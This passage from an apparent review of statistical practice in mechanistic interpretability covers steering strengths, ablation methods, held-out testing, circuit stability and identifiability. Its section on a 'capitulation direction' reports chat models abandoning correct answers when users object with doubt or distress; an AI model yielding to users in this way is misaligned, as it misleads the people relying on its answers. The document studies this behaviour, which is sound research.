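| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | Not scored |

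In all five scored cases, steering appeared to have a larger effect in the agent at some strengths and a smaller effect at others. Llama needed stronger steering as an agent and Qwen2.5-7B needed weaker steering, but at one chosen strength for each model, their ratios were 1.00 and 1.04. A researcher who tested only those strengths would have concluded that running either model as an agent made almost no difference.

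Pinto fitted a curve only if it had at least five strengths, spanning at least a factor of four, with some on each side of the midpoint. Only one of the 25 pairs of curves from Pinto's earlier work met this rule. For the new curves, Pinto dropped incoherent answers, which left as few as 8 of 200 pairs usable at one strength in the OLMo bypass test. The direction of each shift was fairly stable across fitting methods, but its size varied by up to a factor of three.

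### Zero, average or another input?

The kind of intervention can matter as much as its strength. Suppose a head outputs 12 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, and the model's score for an answer is the head's output minus 11. When the head outputs 12, the score is +1.

| Replacement | Value inserted | New score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Randomly drawn value | 10 or 12 | −1 or +1 | 2 or 0 |
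| Value from a contrasting input | 10 | −1 | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | −11 | 12 |

Replacing the head's output with its average removes the information about which kind of input the model is processing, and replacing it with the contrasting value supplies the opposite information. Setting it to zero also removes a constant 11, which carries no information about the input but which the rest of the network needs. A researcher who used only zero could greatly overestimate how much the head's information matters.

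Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that circuit faithfulness scores can change substantially with the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) confirmed this in other models. It tested circuits by replacing the activations outside them with those from a contrasting prompt. When it used average activations instead, the circuits for a docstring task (a docstring is the description attached to a piece of code) scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

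The intervention method can also create an apparent discovery. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits worked slightly better on the kind of input from which they had been extracted, as if the model had specialised circuits. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the researchers replaced activations with resampled ones, but in no model when they used averages, and it vanished or reversed when they used zeros. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to specialisation. However, the test with averages is weak evidence in the larger models, because the core circuit used for comparison had almost stopped working.

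Some results hold for every replacement method tried. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and learns to add the extra 1 to new sums. Removing a set of attention heads returned the model to ordinary addition, whether their outputs were replaced with zero, an average or a value matched to the particular sum. This experiment left most of the network working, whereas a faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit. The difference fits a suggestion in *Circuit Condensation* that results depend more on the replacement method as researchers replace more connections.

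A better measurement can also make a result depend less on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads in the Mary and John circuit. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave accuracy scores (AUC) from 0.603, when zeros replaced the head's output, to 0.753, when averages did. A ranking that accounts for what heads do once others are missing scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of replacement. Much of the error in the first ranking came from testing heads one at a time, and changing the replacement value could not fix that.

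No single method is right for every claim. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends replacing activations with their averages, though it acknowledges that this can create abnormal activations and remove variation the model needs. The paper reports that using averages leads to much more complete circuits than patching does. This is probably because patching cannot detect components that carry the same information in both prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead measures the effect of one fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct for every method.

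### Writing the range into the claim

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the biostatistician Amir Asiaee makes the range part of the quantity that a researcher reports. The researcher states a distribution of inputs, D, and a distribution of interventions, Π, and then estimates

θ = average of Y(x, i), with x drawn from D and i drawn from Π

Here Y is a score between 0 and 1 for one input and one intervention. To test a simplified version of a network, Y can be 1 when the two networks give the same answer under matching interventions and 0 when they don't. For activation patching, Y is the share of the normal behaviour that the patch restores:

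Y = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Asiaee counts values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. This keeps extreme cases from dominating the average, but it can hide reversals. If a patch restores 0.8 of the behaviour on half the inputs and has an effect of −0.8 on the other half, the reported average is 0.4 instead of 0.

The main experiment used a network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified it by keeping 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer, using several methods to choose or combine them. In each trial, both networks processed one image while a random subset of the retained units took their values from a second image. The table shows how often the two networks then predicted the same digit.

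| How the network was simplified | 10% of units swapped | 50% of units swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with fitted linear maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With half the units swapped, no simplified network reached 90% agreement with the original, at this size or at the two smaller sizes tested. A fourth method, which set units to zero and removed their connections, produced only about 10% agreement, no better than guessing among ten digits.

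The test itself probably accounts for part of the drop. Swapping half of the 256 retained units changes half of the simplified layer but only a quarter of the original one, since the original's other 256 units still respond to the first image. The two networks are classifying different mixtures of the two images. Neither mixture has a correct answer, and the original network may never produce such activations on a real image. The 68.9% is still a true result about large swaps, but it is weak evidence of how well the simplified network explains ordinary digit recognition.

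How disagreement was scored also mattered more for large swaps. When at most 20% of units were swapped, three scoring methods gave fidelities between 94% and 99%, with overlapping intervals. At 50%, fidelity was 67.4% when comparing the chosen digits and 57.8% when comparing the full probabilities, and the intervals did not overlap.

### Intervals that allow for watching

Researchers often watch results arrive and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Checking after every run raises that chance, because it gives the researcher many opportunities to stop when the results look strong by luck.

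Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simpler version divides the 5% among all possible checks:

error allowed at check n = 5% × 6 / (π²n²)

This allows a 3.04% chance of a miss at the first check, 0.76% at the second and 0.34% at the third. Over infinitely many checks these chances add up to 5%, so the chance that the interval ever misses the true value is at most 5%, whenever the researcher stops. The interval is wider as a result. After 5,000 runs the margin is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a single check at a number of runs fixed in advance.

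A second version works like a series of bets. For each candidate value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. After n runs the gambler has

K = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(Y₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where each λ is the size of a bet, chosen before the next result arrives. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any m for which this happens.

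Suppose two networks agree on every trial, so Y is always 1, and the researcher wants to rule out an agreement rate of 90%. With bets of 0.5, each trial multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05, so it passes 20 after 62 trials. In the experiment, the best simplified network needed 64 trials to establish agreement above 90% for small swaps, while the simpler interval needed 1,141. The betting method needs fewer trials because it makes use of the low variation in the scores. In Asiaee's simulations, including some that checked the interval after every ten trials, both methods missed the true value no more often than their stated error rates allowed.

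A researcher may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. An ordinary average would then describe those interventions instead of the stated distribution. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each result:

weight = probability under the stated distribution / probability under the sampling actually used

An intervention that the researcher samples ten times too often counts for a tenth as much. This weighting preserved the original claim, but in Asiaee's comparison, sampling guided by past failures needed more trials than ordinary sampling. Showing that one poor simplification was below 70% took a median of 118 trials with guided sampling and 88 with ordinary sampling. Showing that a better one was above 90% took 3,800 and 1,217, respectively.

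The same intervals work for language models. On the Mary and John task, restoring three name mover heads in GPT-2 small recovered 96.4% of the normal behaviour, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Asiaee could establish recovery above 90% in about 100 runs for either set. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of examples, so a precise average can still be a poor test of a mechanism if the interventions were badly chosen. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions.

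### A tuned coefficient or a normal operating range?

Suppose that steering changes a behaviour only at strengths between 2 and 4. Either chance or a real mechanism could explain this narrow range. The researcher may have searched until something worked. With 20 layers and 10 strengths there are 200 combinations, and at a 5% false-positive rate about ten of them would pass even if the direction had no effect. But a real mechanism could also work only within this range, because the signal may be too weak to change the answer below 2, and the steering may disrupt the rest of the network above 4.

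One way to judge whether an effect tells us about normal processing is to measure where ordinary activations lie along the steering direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) defines a strength of 1 as the average gap between two natural classes, such as honest and dishonest answers. If dishonest answers average 2 along the direction and honest ones average 6, strength 1 adds 4. An effect that appears between strengths 0.5 and 1.5 involves changes about as large as the natural gap. An effect that begins at strength 8 requires adding 32, so it is weak evidence about normal processing.

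The experimenter can check this with interchange, which swaps in the value from another natural prompt. If its effect closely matches the steering curve at the same distance, that would support the claim that the result holds in the normal operating range. If steering works but natural values have no effect, the steering result more likely comes from the tuned coefficient, or the steering may be using an off-distribution path.

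The control directions should also get the same search over settings as the real one. Comparing the best of 200 settings for the real direction with a single setting for a random direction favours the real one. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* avoids this by swapping labels within pairs of examples and repeating its entire selection procedure on the altered data. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer, strength and token positions that changed behaviour most while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. That rule is sensible for a practical tool, but a researcher using the result as evidence of a mechanism would also want to know how the controls do under the same rule.

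To find out why an effect ends at high intervention strength, the experimenter can record both the logits for the first word of the answer and the coherence of the full text. If the logits keep moving in the expected direction while the text becomes incoherent, the direction still has its effect and the limit is the model's ability to write. If the logits level off or reverse while the text is still coherent, the limit more likely comes from the mechanism or from how later layers respond.

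A more demanding test is to predict where the range will move. Suppose that a model refuses when its score is positive, and each unit of steering adds 1.5 to the score. A prompt that scores −3 should switch to refusal at strength 2, and one that scores −6 at strength 4. If new prompts switch where their unsteered scores predict, the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of coefficient. Pinto tried a similar prediction for the shift between chat and agent use, but it failed on new data. Neither the models' starting behaviour nor the size of their activations explained the differences in shift. For these models, researchers can measure the range in each setting, but they can't yet predict the range in one setting from the range in the other.

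## What should be held out, and what does a held-out test show?

Pinto found that the forecast failed by testing it on data that hadn't been used to make it. Interpretability researchers need held-out tests like this because they usually scan many layers, heads and intervention strengths, then report the combination with the largest effect. If they measure that effect on the same prompts they used for the search, the result will tend to be too large, even if every calculation is correct.

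### What selection does to the best score

Suppose a researcher removes each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and measures how far the rate of some behaviour falls. None of the heads has any real effect, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest of 144 independent errors is on average about 2.63 standard deviations above zero, so

best score ≈ 2.63 × 2 ≈ 5.3 points

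A significance test that treats this head as the only one tested gives p ≈ 0.009, and about seven of the 144 heads would pass at the 5% level by chance. If the researcher also tries ten strengths for each head, there are 1,440 combinations, and the best score could average up to 6.7 points. The average would probably be lower, because neighbouring strengths give similar results. The winning head's expected effect on new prompts is still zero.

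Selection inflates real effects too. Suppose the heads' true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, and the best is about 5.9. Only a fifth of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between heads, so

expected true effect of the best head = 5.9 × 1² / (1² + 2²) ≈ 1.2 points

Picking the best of many attention heads can inflate its score even on held-out questions, because the search compares all the heads on those same questions. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, measured this inflation while looking for heads whose outputs predict whether a chat model will give up a correct answer when a user objects. They scored each head by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, on questions left out of fitting. When they shuffled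 the labels to remove any real relationship, the best of Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads still scored above 0.82 in one shuffle in twenty. Across the eight models they studied, the score exceeded in one shuffle in twenty ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

### Build, choose, then test once

The usual remedy is to divide the prompts into three parts. The researcher builds the direction or circuit on a development part, chooses the layer and strength on a selection part, and runs the finished design once on a test part.

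Eftekharizadeh used this arrangement in the study of the planted cue. A hash function assigned each question to a part by turning its identifier into a fixed number, so nobody could reshuffle the questions after an unwelcome result. Only failures on the development part could change the design. For example, an early version used a single direction for all the answer options, and the layer it picked turned out to depend on one question. Eftekharizadeh replaced it with a version that fits a direction for each pair of options. If failures on the test part could also change the design, a researcher could keep switching methods until one passed.

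The interventions had no adjustable strength, and Eftekharizadeh ruled out any attempt to keep strengthening them until the written explanations changed, since that would be another search. The three random seeds counted as one analysis, not three chances to succeed. A researcher who wants to check test results as they arrive needs intervals that stay valid under repeated checks, such as those in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*.

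Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer by how well it encoded the cue, without looking at what any intervention did there. This rule is useful even with separate test prompts. Picking the layer where the intervention works best on the selection prompts would favour any layer where an edit changes the output, for whatever reason. The edit may be larger there, or it may activate a hidden pathway. Either effect would reappear on the test prompts, even though the estimate there would be free of selection bias.

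Splitting the data makes every estimate less precise. A rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points with 300 prompts, but 5.0 points if only 100 of them are left for testing. When prompts are scarce, researchers can use each part of the data in turn for testing, as Jalal-Kamali did by swapping the two halves.

### From new prompts to new models

| Held-out material | What the test checks |
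|---|---|
| New prompts from the same template | Whether the result depends on particular names, objects or questions |
| Paraphrases | Whether it depends on the wording |
| New formats or tasks | Whether the component handles a concept or only one way of presenting it |
| New models | Whether the mechanism is common or peculiar to one network |

The tests lower in the table are usually harder to pass, but a failure means something different in each row. If an effect disappears on new prompts from the same template, the original result was probably noise, but if it disappears only when the test moves to a new model, the claim about the old model may still be right.

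Testing with paraphrases can overturn a result that looked solid. In earlier work, Aamir and Bin Adil used one fixed sentence for each kind of objection and found that distress unsettled Llama-3.2-1B much more often than plain doubt did, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five paraphrases of each objection, the ratio was 0.86 and the difference was no longer significant, so the earlier result was specific to the two sentences used.

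In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) held out the question format. They studied function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads. To find the heads, they gave a model examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold", and scrambled the examples so that the pattern disappeared. They then patched in each head's average output from intact prompts, and built the vector from the heads that did most to restore the right answer. They tested seven relations in four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, presenting each relation as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

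Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from different formats. Opiełka and colleagues also built "concept vectors" from heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. They tested both kinds of vector by steering the model towards opposites on prompts with three examples of opposites followed by two translations into French. Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2% as the answer to "salty".

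| Format the vector came from | Largest rise with the function vector | Largest rise with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open questions, French | "su", probably the start of "sucré", 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they found the same function-vector heads again, and the concept-vector heads still had little effect. The results therefore support the claim that the function-vector heads drive the behaviour in several formats, but not the claim that a function vector from one format represents "opposite" in general. A test with new words in the original format could have supported both claims. The reported gains are probably somewhat too large, because the paper uses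 the best strength and number of heads for each model. This selection is unlikely to explain why the multiple-choice vector promotes a bracket.

### How much does a circuit change with the data?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search for a circuit many times under slightly different conditions. Their circuits consist of edges, connections that carry one component's output to another. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of every edge for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, so an edge with a mean effect of 1 might have 0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another.

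Exact measurement is too slow for most searches, so researchers often use edge attribution patching. This method estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to small changes. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Variation between prompts does not by itself make an average unreliable. Over 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean leaves a standard error of only 5% of the mean. The trouble comes when the method has to decide which edges to keep, because edges with nearly equal scores can trade places after a small change in the data. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits in pairs:

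overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 15 have 25 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. A second measure, circuit error, is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

They changed the data by bootstrap resampling, generating new datasets and paraphrasing the prompts. Bootstrap resampling draws a dataset of the same size from the original prompts, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The table gives the average overlap, with the circuit error in brackets.

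| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
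| Average | 0.43 (0.38) | 0.75 (0.16) | 0.80 (0.15) |

Méloux and colleagues read this as a sign that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust. But sampling noise alone does not explain the pattern well, because a new dataset of the same size should change the circuit about as much as a resample of the old one. The circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary and John task also differs greatly between the two columns (0.66 and 0.15), so the experiments probably differed in more than the choice of prompts.

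The choice of method also affected which circuit was found. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven configurations produced circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20. These six included the most typical circuit of the seven, and the other five overlapped with it by only 0.09 to 0.57. Quite different circuits can therefore match the model about equally often. On the Mary and John task, one overlap was as low as 0.07, but those circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they would be poor explanations even if they were stable.

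A small core of edges may persist through this variation. Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once and produced 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and about half of those appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits. The most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of their eight combinations of task and model, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached this level, with an overlap of 1.00, and that circuit had a single edge.

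### Keeping only the stable parts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build a stability check into the search itself:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run any circuit-finding method on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and reject it if it is absent from more than τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

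Changing one example can affect only the runs in which that example survives deletion. With p = 0.6, this is 40% of the runs. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs will therefore still appear in more than 55% after the change. The number of edits that cannot cost a component its majority is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, deleted or replaced example. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run would extend it to 59 such edits, but the search would then need a large dataset to start with.

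Anani and colleagues say that the circuit provably stays the same under such edits, but the arithmetic above guarantees only that the majority does. A component that dropped to 56% would miss the 95% threshold, so the procedure would abstain on it the next time.

On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified and ordinary circuits both answered every prompt correctly, but the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges. They also matched or slightly beat the ordinary circuits on prompts from a different distribution. The gains were larger for image classifiers but are harder to interpret. On one difficult set of photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time, the ordinary circuits 60% and the certified circuits 94%. But Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Also, a circuit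 that is right far more often than the full model is not behaving like the model it is meant to explain.

### Hypothesis tests and a hidden test set

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) formally tested six circuits from the literature. They reasoned that an ideal circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. With the circuit removed, the rest of the network should produce scores unrelated to the full model's. Every edge in the circuit should also matter more than an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

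Two circuits from hand-written Tracr programs passed all three tests. In very small transformers, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed two and a docstring circuit passed one. In GPT-2 small, the Mary and John circuit and the later-year circuit passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary and John circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. A circuit passes two of the tests if they detect no significant problem, so a poor circuit could pass them when the sample is small.

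Shi and colleagues kept the original experimental set-ups, while *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, adds a private test set. Researchers can tune their methods on public data, but they must upload their circuits or learned directions for scoring on prompts they cannot see. For the Mary and John task, the private prompts contain names and objects that do not appear in the public data. The private set has 1,000 prompts for that task but only 50 for simple multiple-choice questions.

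*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on this benchmark. One score measures how far circuits of nine sizes are from matching the model's preference for the right answer, where 0 is a perfect match. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, the best existing methods 0.03 and the best entries 0.02. No method was best in every case. One of those best entries scored 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Another entry was among the best on Mary and John in all four models but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where a standard method scored 0.09.

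In a separate track, competitors had to find the part of an activation that encodes a given variable, such as a city's country. One team raised the average accuracy of distributed alignment search on countries in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% by adding a nonlinear step.

### A direction for giving in to the user

Aamir and Bin Adil combined several of these safeguards in their study of capitulation. They tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions, and a user then objected by expressing doubt, citing an expert, showing distress or appealing to what other people think. A case is a "flip" if the model was right and then committed to a wrong answer, and a "hold" if it stayed right.

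To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation for holds from the average for flips within each question that produced both, then averaged the differences over questions. This keeps the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones. Their validation gate, set in advance, required the direction's AUROC on left-out questions to be at least 0.70 and to exceed the shuffled-label mean by more than two standard deviations. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to separate conversations with an objection from those without. The AUROC was 1.000 in every model, so the procedure can find an obvious direction, though it might still miss a faint one.

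Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed the gate. Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer and counted flips on questions they had not used to fit it.

| Model | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Gate | Change in flips after removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | Failed | −2.1 points (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | Passed | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
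| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | Passed | +1.4 points (−2.0 to 4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | Passed | Not yet tested |

In Qwen2.5-7B, flips fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so nearly three-quarters remained. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that removing a direction matters only when it passes the gate by a comfortable margin. The evidence for this pattern is weak. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction might matter as much as the one in the 7B model. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B excludes such a fall, but its direction passed the 0.70 gate by only 0.01 at the best of about thirty layers, and selection among layers could account for a margin that small. The control for Qwen2.5-7B was a failed direction in another model rather than a shuffled-label direction in the same one, so part of the 4.8-point fall could come from the removal procedure. If the pattern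 holds, removal should have no effect in Qwen2.5-14B. The original plan required that test, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed it because of a spending limit.

They also describe five hazards that changed their results:

1. Lower numerical precision changed the label of about one conversation in ten, although the model and prompts were the same.
2. Some models withdraw an answer without giving another. Counting these cases as flips reversed a comparison in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the odds ratio between distress and plain doubt went from 0.41 to 1.47.
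3. Some paraphrases left out an explicit request to reconsider, and models responded to the framing instead, for example by saying that they have no friends. Between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals were of this kind.
4. The software that allows interventions made Llama-3.1-8B repeat itself in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in ordinary software with the same weights.
5. The shuffled-label threshold was unsuitable for single heads, whose shuffled scores vary widely. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.840, above the 0.821 that allows for the search over all heads, but it failed because its own threshold was 0.924.

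### Committing to a prediction in advance

Aamir and Bin Adil published their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data, a practice called preregistration. According to *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), this lets readers see which parts of an analysis were planned and learn of null results that might otherwise go unreported. Here, readers can see that one prediction was wrong. Aamir and Bin Adil had expected that, in models of every size, objections would make correct answers wrong at a higher rate than they made wrong answers correct. In the Qwen models, the ratio of the two rates fell from 5.0 in the smallest to 0.7 in the largest. They also kept the faulty threshold for single heads as their official criterion and reported the better one beside it.

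*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports a preregistered grid of interventions on Mamba-2, a language model that is not a transformer. The researchers repeated 102 of the experiments on a second collection of text. One finding, about newline tokens, did not hold there, so the paper restricts it to the first collection.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure, Predict-Intervene-Validate, that holds out whole networks. The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it, and tests it blind on models that did not inform it. The researcher then intervenes at several strengths, with controls, and finally applies the claim to a new setting without retuning.

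Bugaud tried the procedure on Elman networks, small networks that process a sequence one step at a time. The blind prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses missed the thresholds set in advance, so the thresholds were strict enough to rule out ideas that had seemed worth testing. Altering the proposed mechanism caused the predicted disruption in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

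Few researchers could train 300 large language models, but they could make a blind prediction about how a single model will respond to new prompts. For example, they could list which new questions the model will stop getting wrong once they remove a direction.

### Effects that replicate for the wrong reason

Testing on new data protects against mistaking noise for an effect, but not against a confound present in every sample. In the earlier refusal example, the probe that reads only tone would score about 95% again on a thousand new requests from the same source, even though the model ignores tone.

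Aamir and Bin Adil found a confound like this in their own data. Heads in a model's first layer have processed little more than the words of the prompt, so their activations should not predict whether the model will give in to an objection. Yet 57.1% of these heads in Qwen2.5-7B beat their shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25.0% in the middle third of the layers. Each question had appeared only once with each kind of objection, so in all 1,499 matched pairs, the flip and the hold on the same question followed different kinds. A head's activations could therefore predict flips partly by encoding the kind of objection, and could do so equally well on a held-out question.

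To see how much this mattered, they fitted a separate direction within each kind of objection. All 46 cosine similarities between these directions were positive, which suggests that the main direction does more than detect wording. But some were weak, and the lowest was 0.10, in Qwen2.5-7B.

An intervention's effect can also replicate on held-out data for the wrong reason. Eftekharizadeh's largest effect appeared on unseen questions, but directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of it. A direction that works through one of Liu and Chen's planted pathways can succeed on new prompts because the pathway is in the model rather than the data. Arad and colleagues raise a similar concern, that the nonlinear methods in their competition might score well even on hidden prompts by computing the variable themselves.

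Held-out data can expose a confound only if they separate the possible causes. A test of whether harmfulness or tone causes refusal needs polite harmful requests and hostile harmless ones, where tone predicts the wrong response every time. New prompts may never expose a hidden pathway, so the experimenter also has to repeat the successful intervention while keeping later activations in their normal range and check whether the effect remains.

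## Can interventions single out one mechanism?

An intervention's effect can appear on new prompts, exceed every control and occur with all activations in their normal range, and still fit more than one account of how the model works. Suppose a chat model has an early signal *a* and a later signal *b*. Both equal 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever *b* is 1. This pattern could come from a chain, in which *b* copies *a*, or from a fork, in which *b* is computed directly from the request and *a* affects nothing.

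| Run | Chain | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | refuses | refuses |
| Harmless request | answers | answers |
| Harmful request, *b* set to 0 | answers | answers |
| Harmless request, *b* set to 1 | refuses | refuses |
| Harmful request, *a* set to 0 | answers | refuses |

An experimenter who has tried only the first four kinds of run cannot tell the circuits apart, and more prompts would not help, because both circuits would give the same result on each one. A single run with *a* set to 0 distinguishes them.

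Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an equivalence class if the available ways of interacting with the model cannot distinguish them. Evidence identifies a quantity if every hypothesis still in the class gives it the same value. The first four kinds of run identify the effect of *b*, because removing it ends refusals in both circuits. The effect of *a* remains unidentified, because removing it would end every refusal in the chain and none in the fork. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

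### How many explanations fit a small network?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Starting from circuits, they found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had, on average, 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidate procedures for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They tested each match by interchange and found 159 with perfect accuracy, including some for each procedure.

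A made-up network shows how one circuit can be interpreted in two ways. It computes the distance between two neurons, u = 2A + B and v = A + 2B, and outputs 1 if that distance is above zero and 0 otherwise.

| A | B | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If values of 2 or more count as "on", u stores A, v stores B, and the output reports whether they differ. If u counts as on from 1 and v only at 3, u represents "at least one", v represents "both", and the output represents "at least one but not both". Both readings fit all four inputs, but interchange interventions can contradict them. Combining u from the input (0, 1) with v from (1, 0) gives an output of 0, while the second reading predicts 1. Combining u from (1, 0) with v from (1, 1) contradicts the first reading. Causal tests are therefore stricter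 than checking consistency on ordinary inputs, but in the trained XOR network even perfect interchange accuracy did not decide between two algorithms.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates.

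These counts prove that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but they do not show how many explanations a language model has. The circuit search also did not require minimality, so a circuit could count again with an idle connection added. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

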